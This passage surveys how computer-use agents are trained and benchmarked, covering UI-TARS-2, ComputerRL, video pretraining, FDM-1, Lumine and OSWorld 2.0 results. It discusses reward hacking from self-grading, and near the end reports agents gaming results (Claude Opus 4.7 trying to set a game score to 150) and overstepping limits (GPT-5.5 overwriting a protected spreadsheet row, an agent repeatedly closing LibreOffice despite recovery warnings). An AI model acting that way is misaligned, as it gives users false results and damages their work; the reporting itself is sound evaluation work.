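The third step was reinforcement learning on three main kinds of task. The first was answering obscure questions by reading web pages on the screen. For example, one question might be which record label signed a band, with the band identified only by clues such as its members' home towns. The second was ordinary tasks on 690 websites. AI models wrote these tasks after examining what each site could do. The third was browser games, some taken from the web and others programmed by language models.

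ByteDance then repeated the cycle. The newly trained agent attempted more tasks, and ByteDance used its best attempts as training data for the second stage and weaker ones for the first.

### Rewards and the learning algorithm

In the games, a short script read the score, the level or the remaining lives directly from the running program, whereas Universe had to recognise the score on the screen. For the questions, a language model compared the agent's answer with the correct one. The website tasks had neither a checking program nor a known answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded, using the written history and the last five screenshots.

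An agent that learns from grades it gives itself may learn to produce attempts that only look successful, much as the boat in CoastRunners learned to collect points without racing. ByteDance tested the grader on 300 attempts that people had labelled. The grader scored 83.8 out of 100 on F1, which combines how often its "success" verdicts are right with the share of real successes it finds. It marked a relatively large number of failures as successes. The agent improved anyway, and ByteDance found no substantial cheating when it inspected the rewards by hand. ByteDance's explanation is that a failed attempt can contain many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake still teaches the agent something useful.

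Other researchers are more worried about this. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) calls the lack of a reliable, scalable reward a central bottleneck and warns that using a model's verdicts naively can make training unstable. Programs that check the outcome avoid the problem, but *OSReward* (2026) points out that each task needs its own program and that many real tasks have no outcome a program can check.

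For the learning itself, ByteDance used PPO, as OpenAI had on the Sonic games. Let $\rho_t$ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO changes the network to increase the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

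where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. If the upper limit is 1.2, for instance, the network gains nothing by raising a good action's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one round. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the policy too much. ByteDance raised the upper limit so that unusual actions could catch on faster.

With Universe, OpenAI had wanted to train a single agent on everything, but ByteDance judged joint training across all its environments too unstable and expensive. It instead trained separate copies of the model on questions, websites, games and other tools, then took a weighted average of their parameters. The merged agent did almost as well as the best specialised copy on tasks that combined several skills.

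### The engineering compared with Universe

OpenAI blamed Universe's poor results on environments that ran in real time without waiting for the agent and often misread the state of the game. The newer systems avoid most of these faults.

| | Universe | UI-TARS-2 and later systems |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The program keeps running while the agent chooses | The agent acts and then receives the result; some games can run faster than normal |
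| Start of a task | A script clicks through the opening menus | The environment loads a saved or prepared state |
| Scale | Hundreds of environments at once, according to OpenAI | Thousands of virtual machines |
| Reward | A network reads the score; most environments have no reward | A program inspects the result, or a model judges it |

OpenAI had warned users of Universe that an agent could not take "thinking breaks". UI-TARS-2 takes about four seconds for each round of observing, reasoning and acting, so it could not have steered a car in Dusk Drive. ByteDance tested it on 15 games, mostly puzzles such as 2048, in which nothing changes until the player makes a move. The newer agents have therefore not solved the problem of acting quickly, because their developers mostly chose software that doesn't require it.

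Running many machines reliably was still difficult in 2025. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ComputerRL* that OSWorld's virtual machines froze and lost their network connections when many ran at once. They rebuilt the system to support several thousand and trained with 1,024 at a time. OpenAI's Pong and Neon Race agents had used 16 or 32 workers.

Computing resources are another limit, because each attempt normally needs its own running copy of the software. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets several attempts share one running copy while each keeps its own files, databases and login sessions. With eight environments running at once, this produced up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same time and used about a ninth of the memory per environment.

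CUA-Sandbox can also copy an environment mid-task and continue from there in two different ways. Pix2Act's tree search relied on a similar ability.

### What reinforcement learning added

ByteDance published scores from before and after reinforcement learning. Three other projects also reported how well their models did before any of their own training. Lai and colleagues measured each stage of training on the language model Qwen2.5-14B, and Yan and colleagues did the same with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two larger Qwen3.5 models on tasks that AI agents had generated.

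| System | Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | OSWorld | – | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Online-Mind2Web | – | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| UI-TARS-2 | AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | – | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| UI-TARS-2 | 15 browser games, people = 100 | – | 44.3 | 59.8 |
| ComputerRL | OSWorld | 15.2 | 31.9 | 45.8 |
| CUA-Sandbox | OSWorld | 15.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
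| CUA-Gym, smaller model | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | about 53 | 62.1 |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2 | – | 72.6 |

Where the table separates the two stages, reinforcement learning added about 4 to 14 percentage points on OSWorld. These gains are useful, but each system had reached most of its final score before reinforcement learning began. In ComputerRL, the starting model and imitation training together account for 31.9 of the final 45.8 points.

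The ByteDance figures probably understate how much trial and error contributed. The agent in the "after imitation" column had learned partly from successful attempts by earlier versions of UI-TARS-2, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. In the other three projects, the recordings for imitation came from stronger models. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

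UI-TARS-2 also provides some evidence of the transfer that OpenAI hoped for. Most of its website and question tasks took place in a browser, but its scores rose on desktop and phone tasks too. The evidence is limited because the merged agent included copies trained with other tools, and the gain on OSWorld was only about 17 of 369 tasks.

ComputerRL shows why the starting model matters so much to the learning algorithm. Lai and colleagues had the agent attempt each task 16 times. Every correctly formatted action in a successful attempt received a reward of 1, and every action in a failed attempt received 0. The advantage of an action with reward $r$ was

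$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across the 16 attempts. If all 16 fail, the agent learns nothing from that task, as in World of Bits. A model that succeeds in 15% of attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, so nearly all of the computing time would be wasted. (Both figures treat all tasks as equally hard.)

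Learning can also stall when an agent's behaviour varies too little. After about 180 updates, the ComputerRL agent had become so predictable that it hardly improved further. Lai and colleagues then trained it to imitate a varied selection of its own earlier successes. This made its behaviour more varied but barely changed its score, which went from 42.0 to 41.5. A second round of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 45.8.

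ComputerRL had an easier interface than UI-TARS-2. Its text-only models read a list of on-screen elements and could call 103 ready-made commands for programs such as spreadsheets. In a separate comparison, such commands raised GPT-4o's score from 11.2% to 26.2% without further training.

Practice also made agents faster. Wang and colleagues' smaller model learned to issue several safe actions in one turn, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and selecting PDF. This shortened its attempts by 33 to 45% at the same level of performance. Microsoft reports that reinforcement learning in its Echoverse environments taught an agent to finish in fewer steps and improved its performance beyond what imitation had achieved.

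High scores on OSWorld do not guarantee similar results on other software. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a new set of desktop tasks. EvoCUA-8B, which scored 46.1% on OSWorld, scored 10.9% on the new tasks, and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. The CUA-Gym models gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld, but only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, whose websites were not in their training.

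### Training without the prior

Lai and colleagues call their starting model "untrained", but it had already gone through general pretraining. None of the reports on UI-TARS-2, ComputerRL, CUA-Sandbox and CUA-Gym describes a run that began with random weights. Their before-and-after scores therefore measure how much reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model, not what the same machines, tasks and rewards would have achieved without pretraining.

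The closest thing to such a test is two of ByteDance's games that the agent could barely play at first. In Free-the-key, reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0 to 0.7, while people scored 5.5. In Yarn-untangle, its score rose from 4.3 to 7.0, while people scored 19.8. ByteDance calls this "from-zero learning", but a model that scores zero at a puzzle may still be able to recognize a key and drag things with a mouse.

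In a few other games, practice soon stopped helping, and in one of them, Gem-11, the agent's score fell from 84.9 before reinforcement learning to 63.9 at the end. ByteDance suspects that the starting model's reasoning limited the gains. This is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the training with a stronger or weaker starting model.

### Environments that AI agents build

In CUA-Gym, AI agents did most of the work that Universe had left to programmers, and produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. The environments are 16 desktop programs and 94 imitations of web applications. One imitation mail program can serve many tasks because the software can start it with an empty inbox, a few messages about a deadline or a large backlog.

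For each task, one agent sets up the starting state and a second state in which the task is complete. Another agent writes a program to check whether the task is done. This agent is given the instruction and both states, but not the scripts that created them. With the scripts, it might write a program that checks whether the agent in training followed the same procedure instead of whether it completed the task. The two agents revise their work until the program can tell the two states apart, and a stronger model then attempts the task to confirm that it is possible.

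Wang and colleagues used these environments to test the value of variety, the main idea behind Universe. They fine-tuned one model on 3,000 recordings from 10 environments and another on 3,000 recordings from 80. The second model did modestly better on OSWorld. Doubling the recordings from the 80 environments helped considerably more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data can't replace variety, but they did not make the direct comparison by testing 6,000 recordings from 10 environments. They also used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much.

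*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the rebuilding of real websites, which World of Bits had only recorded and replayed. Its builder agent explores a site in a browser, notes what changes after each action, and writes a working local copy that researchers can reset. A separate agent then compares the copy with the original and sends faults back for repair. This check matters because the builder had approved its own work in 219 of 229 reports, while the separate agent found discrepancies in 39.

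The system has produced 244 websites and 12,984 tasks that agents have carried out and automatic evaluators have accepted. Recorded AI model costs averaged $2.63 per site across 84 sites, excluding some calls and the cost of running browsers. Copying the original sites' appearance was easier than reproducing their functions. Human judges preferred WebAnything's pages to those of WebHarbor, a partly hand-built collection, in 12 of 14 comparisons, but WebAnything's sites passed 63% of the functional tests, compared with 77% for WebHarbor's.

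Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,856 recordings from these sites increased the number of tasks it completed on REAL, a separate benchmark of replica websites, from 22 to 31 out of 91. The model was trained to imitate the recordings, so this result shows that the environments produce useful recordings, but not how well they work for reinforcement learning.

### Practising in text and acting on screenshots

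An agent can fail because it doesn't know what to do or because it misreads the screen. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) separated the two causes on a simulated phone with Chinese-language apps such as WeChat and Alipay. A language model learned to operate the phone entirely from text lists of the visible elements. It first imitated scripted demonstrations and then retrained on its own successful attempts, a simple relative of reinforcement learning. Practising on screenshots would have taken about seven times as much GPU time per attempt. For the final test, a vision-language model turned each screenshot into the same kind of list.

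| Policy | Accurate text | Screenshots, original reader | Screenshots, trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| Practice in text | 87.5% | 43.0% | 80.9% |
| Practice on screenshots | 86.6% | 55.6% | 78.2% |

The policy trained in text could do most of the tasks in text, but it failed at more than half when it relied on the original reader. Xu and Wang then trained only the reader, on about 2,000 screenshots with correct lists, which recovered most of the lost performance. Training the policy with the original reader on about as many screenshots helped much less. The original reader tended to miss the same buttons and labels, so correct examples could fix those errors directly.

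Better reading did not help the language model that had no training on the tasks. It succeeded in only 21.0% of attempts with perfectly accurate text, so it lacked both a good reader and knowledge of how to operate the apps. Demonstrations could supply most of that knowledge. A policy trained only to imitate them reached 75.9% with the trained reader. Practice added five points, but Xu and Wang could not confirm that the difference was real.

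Neither skill carried over well to new material. When Xu and Wang left an app's screenshots out of the reader's training, the reader made fewer errors on that app than before, but the agent completed no more tasks. The policies mostly failed at new kinds of task even when given accurate text.

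## Agents trained on screen recordings

UI-TARS-2, ComputerRL and the CUA-Gym models began as pretrained language models. Other developers have pretrained agents on video of people using computers. If such recordings alone are enough to train a capable agent, then the agents of 2016 and 2017 failed because they lacked prior experience, and language was only one way to supply it.

There are millions of hours of tutorials, coding sessions and game play on the web, but the videos rarely come with a record of the user's keystrokes and mouse movements. Behavioural cloning needs that record, so DeepMind had to pay people for its MiniWoB demonstrations.

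### How Video PreTraining works

At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to infer the missing actions. They trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. The method has three steps:

1. Contractors play the game while software records their keys and mouse. From these recordings, a network called an inverse dynamics model learns to infer which action produced each change on the screen.
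2. The inverse dynamics model labels a much larger collection of web video with the actions it infers.
3. A policy learns to predict those actions by behavioural cloning.

This works because inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one. If $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $T$ the last step of the clip, the inverse dynamics model and the policy estimate, respectively,

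$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The inverse dynamics model is given frames from after the action, so when the view swings to the left, it only has to infer that the player moved the mouse left. The policy has to predict what a player would want to do, using nothing after step $t$. In OpenAI's tests, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

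The contractors recorded 1,962 hours of play, and the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not seen. Web searches found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. Baker and colleagues filtered out clips with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor recordings would have been enough, which Baker and colleagues estimated would cost about $2,000.

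### Results in Minecraft

After cloning alone, the agent could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by stacking blocks under itself. It could also make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 actions in a row. But it made one only about every five hours, while the contractors made more than five an hour.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players over 20. The agent earned a reward for each item it needed along the way, so rewards were less sparse than on a web form, but exploration was still very hard. To collect a log, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps. An agent that presses it at random half the time succeeds about once in $2^{60}$ tries, or roughly a billion billion.

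| Policy before reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collects logs |
| Cloned from 70,000 hours of video | Mines iron ore and makes furnaces |
| The same, then cloned further on videos of the early game | Makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

People with the same goal and time limit made the pickaxe in 12% of attempts. The agent made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in over 80% of attempts, compared with 57% for people. It also collected diamonds slightly more often, in almost 20% of attempts compared with 15%.

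This experiment tested the same task and rewards with and without pretraining, a comparison missing from the reports on UI-TARS-2 and its successors. The only text in the pretraining was the words visible in the game. Even after pretraining, the agent practiced for at least 1.3 million ten-minute games, or about 25 years of play.

Baker and colleagues also had to stop practice from erasing what the agent had learned from video, so they penalised it for moving too far from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe before learning that one was useful.

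OpenAI called the result "a step towards general computer-using agents". But Minecraft was a favourable place to start, because players gather materials and make tools in much the same order. An agent that copies the typical player is therefore usually pursuing the right goal. In an office program, the right next step depends much more on what the user wants.

### Standard Intelligence's FDM-1

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, applied the method to computers in general. Its post *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model called FDM-1. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, about 20 times as many as OpenAI had used. It then used that model to label 11 million hours of video and trained FDM-1 on part of the result. The post doesn't give the size of that part.

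Inferring actions from a desktop recording is often easy. When a "K" appears in a document, somebody probably pressed the K key. Copying is harder to infer because nothing visible happens until the user pastes. The inverse dynamics model therefore processes a whole stretch of video, fills in the actions it predicts with the highest confidence, and uses those to infer the rest.

Long recordings also have to fit into the model's memory. OpenAI's Minecraft agent could use only the last six seconds of video, which is too short for most office work. Standard Intelligence trained a video encoder, a network that turns frames into a compact code, by hiding information and making the network predict it. The code takes up less space for a pointer crossing an empty screen than for a page of dense text. About 1 hour 40 minutes of video at 30 frames per second fits into a million tokens, the units these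 models process, which averages fewer than six tokens per frame. The company estimates that a typical vision-language model uses a million tokens on one minute of such video, or more than 500 per frame.

FDM-1 outputs key presses and small mouse movements, without written reasoning. The company demonstrated it on three tasks:

- In the 3D design program Blender, it shaped a polygon into a gear.
- In a mock banking app, it found a bug by trying many unusual sequences of actions.
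- It steered a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys, after additional training on less than an hour of driving data.

These demonstrations are impressive because they need continuous mouse movement or quick reactions, which screenshot agents handle badly. But the post gives no success rate for any of them, and no score on OSWorld or another public benchmark. The company's internal tests cover skills such as typing, memory, hitting targets and operating menus, and it used them mainly to compare training data. In them, FDM-1 learned mouse control better from the automatically labelled video than from the contractors' recordings, but improved more slowly at typing and verbal understanding. Standard Intelligence attributes the slower improvement to errors in the labels.

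That explanation is plausible. *Pixels to Keys* (2026), by NVIDIA researchers, points out that good overall accuracy can hide failures on rare actions, and in office work a rare key combination may be the one that matters. Labels can also be less accurate on unfamiliar software. In *D2E* (2025), an inverse dynamics model trained on several desktop games correctly identified 63% of keyboard actions in a shooter it had not been trained on. Standard Intelligence gives no comparable figure for its model.

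Standard Intelligence has since raised $75 million, according to its *A Brief Fundraising Update*, and expects video pretraining to produce superhuman performance on general computer tasks. Its investors and advisers include Karpathy, who had blamed Universe's failure partly on the lack of a pretrained language model.

### A game agent with published results

ByteDance has published much fuller results for a game agent in *Lumine* (2025). Lumine plays Genshin Impact, a role-playing game set in a large 3D world, with a mouse and keyboard. Unlike OpenAI's Minecraft agent, it started from a pretrained vision-language model, with 7 billion parameters. ByteDance then trained it in three stages:

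1. It cloned 1,731 hours of human play, from which it learned to pick things up, fight, use menus and find its way.
2. It trained on 200 hours of play paired with written instructions.
3. It trained on 15 hours of play with written reasoning, so that it could stop to think when a situation called for it.

After the second stage, Lumine completed more than 80% of short tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes. The final version finished a storyline that takes people about five hours. The first-stage recordings included people playing that storyline, but the agent also completed a one-hour mission in a region absent from its training, which is a better test of generality. Without further training, it finished the opening chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, which lasts about five hours, and a 100-minute mission in a third, Wuthering Waves.

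These results come closer to what Sutskever wanted from Universe than anything OpenAI achieved with it, though they come from three role-playing games with similar conventions. Some of the evidence is also weak, since ByteDance based its success rates on only three trials per scene, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *GameHorizon Suite*.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across many more games. They pretrained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games. They chose videos that show the player's controller on screen, so software could read the button presses directly (*Cortex*, 2026). On unfamiliar games, the pretrained agent's success rate was at best 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of an agent trained from scratch, which is a useful but modest gain.

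### Software that does not wait

Like Universe's agents, Lumine had to keep up with a running game. It processes the screen five times a second and produces six short actions each time. ByteDance had to make the model about 25 times faster to reach that speed. FDM-1 is faster still. It uses the same kind of remote-desktop connection as Universe, but its loop from screen capture to action takes 11 milliseconds, compared with at least 40 in Universe.

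General-purpose models are much slower. *PlayCraft* (2026) notes that they can start playing an unfamiliar game from screenshots and a short written instruction because they already know the genre's conventions. But they often lose if the game continues while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 50 games and web tasks that people can complete only by acting in time, such as winning a live auction. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in browser games.

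| Model and harness | Test | Success with the clock paused | Success with the clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Realtime-Bench | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Realtime-Bench | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one action per reply | GameWorld | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | GameWorld | 82.9% | 80.0% |

AutoPILOT avoids most of the loss by letting the model write a small program that plays for it. In a spaceship game, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code that finds the ship by its blue pixels and the bullets by their magenta ones, then dodges while firing. The program acts about every 0.4 seconds, while a typical reply from the model takes 6.1 seconds. The model takes over again when the program finishes, signals that it needs help or reaches an unexpected screen.

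The method depends heavily on being able to restart after a failure, which an agent bidding in a real auction can't do. On another set of games, in which an idle player soon loses, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time without restarts and 54.2% with up to 20.

People still outperform agents at fast games. In Realtime-Bench, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. But speed alone was not enough. One model that responded in less than a second succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the benchmark's full set of tasks.

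The order was reversed on the web tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in 7.3%. The people were paid volunteers who had to read unfamiliar rules under time pressure. The agents also received a list of the clickable elements, and the clock did not run while the software carried out their clicks and typing. Even so, the result gives some support to the claim by the heads of OpenAI's computer-use product, reported in Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), that agents now use a computer faster than an ordinary person. An agent can finish a form first because it reads faster, even if it is slower to make each click.

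### Whether instructions still require language

The Minecraft experiment is good evidence that pretraining without language can make reinforcement learning work. But a computer-control agent also has to follow instructions, and OpenAI's main Minecraft models had no way to receive them.

Baker and colleagues tried to make the agent follow written instructions. About 17,000 hours of their videos had captions of what the player was saying, such as a plan to chop some trees. They trained a smaller version of the agent on these captions together with the video. When they gave it the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds", it collected more seeds than otherwise, and similar sentences worked for wood and dirt. Requests to gather flowers or hunt had no such effect. When asked for a wooden pickaxe, the agent often made a stone one if it had the materials, as most players would. Baker and colleagues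 judged this control too weak to be useful in practice.

The later agents that follow instructions well, such as Lumine and SIMA 2, contain a language model. SIMA 2 uses Google's Gemini to pursue written goals in 3D games. Instructions also seem to help with planning. When Wang, Yin and colleagues gave models written goals as well as images from a game, the models' accuracy at predicting a player's future actions rose by 7.2 percentage points.

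FDM-1 also learned from a great deal of language, although Standard Intelligence used no pretrained language model. According to a footnote in the company's post, the training data included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, partly to prepare the model for instructions. The company reports no test of how well FDM-1 follows written requests.

Pretraining on recordings can therefore teach an agent to operate software, and can probably supply much of the prior that the early agents lacked. None of these systems shows that pretraining without language can teach an agent to understand requests. A direct test would be to train FDM-1 with and without the transcripts, then give both versions the same OSWorld tasks. The version trained without transcripts would still need some way to connect a request like "duplicate the last two slides" with the actions in the recordings.

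## OSWorld 2.0 and tasks that take people hours

By mid-2026, the best agents scored so high on the first OSWorld that it no longer distinguished well between them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the revised version, more than people had managed on the original, but those tasks take a person only about two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a successor, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent at launch completed 20.6% of them.

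### An expense claim

One workflow begins with a request to submit a reimbursement claim in an expense system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to read the company's guide to find the right account codes. It then collects receipts from a mailbox, checks them against charges in a bank account, and finds the employee's personal details in an earlier claim. While it works, an e-mail arrives that changes the task. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by a language model given a limited set of facts about the case.

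Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 on the first OSWorld. Most of the 318 calls were single actions, such as a click. XLANG Lab built and hosts 31 websites for the tasks, including a bank, a mail service and a team chat. Each site starts in the same state every time, and a program can inspect it afterwards.

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. The tasks are therefore realistic, but people in the professions concerned did not write most of them. Two other annotators completed each task before XLANG Lab accepted it, so people can do all of them.

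### Full completion and partial credit

The first OSWorld gave a pass or a fail. In OSWorld 2.0, each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, with more weight on the important and difficult ones. If $w_j$ is the weight of checkpoint $j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and $c_j$ is 1 when the agent passes it and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

$$S = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

The benchmark has two main scores. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes ($S = 1$), as Epoch AI explains. The partial score is the average of $S$ over all tasks, so it includes progress on unfinished tasks. An expense claim with the right receipts but one wrong account code counts as a failure in binary accuracy, but may count as 0.9 in the partial score's average.

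These are some of XLANG Lab's results at launch, with up to 500 steps per task:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish, since $(54.8 - 20.6) / (100 - 20.6) = 0.43$. That is real progress, but a task such as filing an expense claim is useful to the user only when it is finished.

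Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and the models in this comparison completed none of the longer ones.

Task length alone doesn't explain the low scores, because short tasks were often hard too. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, the average partial score across five agents was above 70% on only one in nine and below 30% on four in nine. The average includes weak models, so the best agents did better.

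### How the agents failed

XLANG Lab concluded that agents often failed because they lost track of the job, and seldom because they couldn't click or write code. In one task, the agent records approved purchases in a spreadsheet while colleagues change the rules by chat. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one approval. On the expense claim, it gathered much of the evidence but got details of the daily allowances and attachments wrong. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence instead of asking the user for it.

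Other failures came from a lack of specialist skill. Given an engineering drawing, agents built a support bracket in the design program FreeCAD that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

The agents also did little to correct themselves. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. *OSWorld 2.0* identifies this as an area where better training could bring large gains.

A few tasks have screens that keep changing. On a hotel booking site, an advertisement drifts across the page, and by the time the agent clicks its close button, the button has moved. In a talk recounted in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), project leader Mengqi Yuan compared such agents to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act. Universe's agents had the same problem with games that kept running, but it explains few of the failures here because only 6 of the 108 tasks involve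 it.

### Scores since the launch

In August 2026, reported scores were 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.2% for Navigator n2, an agent from the company Yutori, and 73.0% for Sai, from the company Simular. Steel.dev and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) show that all three are partial scores, for which the matching June figure is 54.8%. Comparing them with June's 20.6% completion rate would wrongly suggest a threefold improvement in two months. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% of the tasks in a run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, and Simular reported that Sai completed 28.3%. Yutori's leaderboard gives only a partial score for Navigator n2.

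Later models did much better. The table combines Steel.dev's records with the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* as of early December 2026.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
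| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, on a subset of the tasks |

On these figures, the best completion rate more than doubled in less than six months. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Snorkel AI lists another run of Claude Opus 5, with the same stated settings, that completed only 31.4% of the tasks. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. Even 31.4% is about 50% higher than the best result in June. Claude Fable 5.1's score may understate its ability, because Anthropic's safeguards stopped it on some tasks, which then counted as zero.

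Speed and cost also improved. In OpenAI's simulations, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are faster than a skilled person, who takes 96 minutes to complete the median task, but the models don't always complete theirs. Simular reported that Sai cost $15.70 per task. Including failed attempts, that is about $56 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Claude Opus 4.8 in June.

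The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026 and have no OSWorld 2.0 score on either list. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of them and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. In July, the best result on an earlier leaderboard for that benchmark was 26.2%. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs, rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2.

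These gains are stronger evidence of better professional work in general than of better computer control, because Agents' Last Exam also lets agents run commands, write code and call APIs. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.

### Code or clicks

OSWorld 2.0 also lets agents use code. In XLANG Lab's tests, the models received only screenshots and sent mouse and keyboard actions, but they could open a terminal on the desktop and type commands into it. Terminal commands made up 25% of all actions, and clicks made up 27%. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives the model a direct command line as well as the mouse and keyboard, so its scores don't measure screen control alone. Steel.dev calls Sai a "neuro-symbolic agent" but doesn't list its tools.

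The main objection to the scores in Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) is that agents sometimes bypass the graphical interface. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal API and sent the reservation directly to it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in a similar way. GPT-5.5 also wrote a Python script for a task that involved combining two images in the image editor GIMP. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 directly.

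According to Steelman Labs, agents do this because they can't operate an interface as well as a person. On WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require quick reactions and motor control, people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse. Steelman Labs is developing a separate, faster model to handle the pointer, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

One reply is that users want the task done and don't care how. Somebody who needs a hotel suite gets the same reservation whether the agent clicks a button or calls an API. Office workers who can write scripts do so for the same reason. Steelman Labs acknowledges this argument but answers that some work can only be done through the interface, that reverse-engineering a website takes more effort than clicking, and that software may behave unexpectedly when an agent uses it in ways its designers didn't intend.

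XLANG Lab's results support the last point. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row. Another agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. The hotel reservation is harmless in comparison, unless the page the agent skipped included a cancellation fee or a condition the user should have seen. Cheating at a game is a different problem, because the user didn't ask for a false score.

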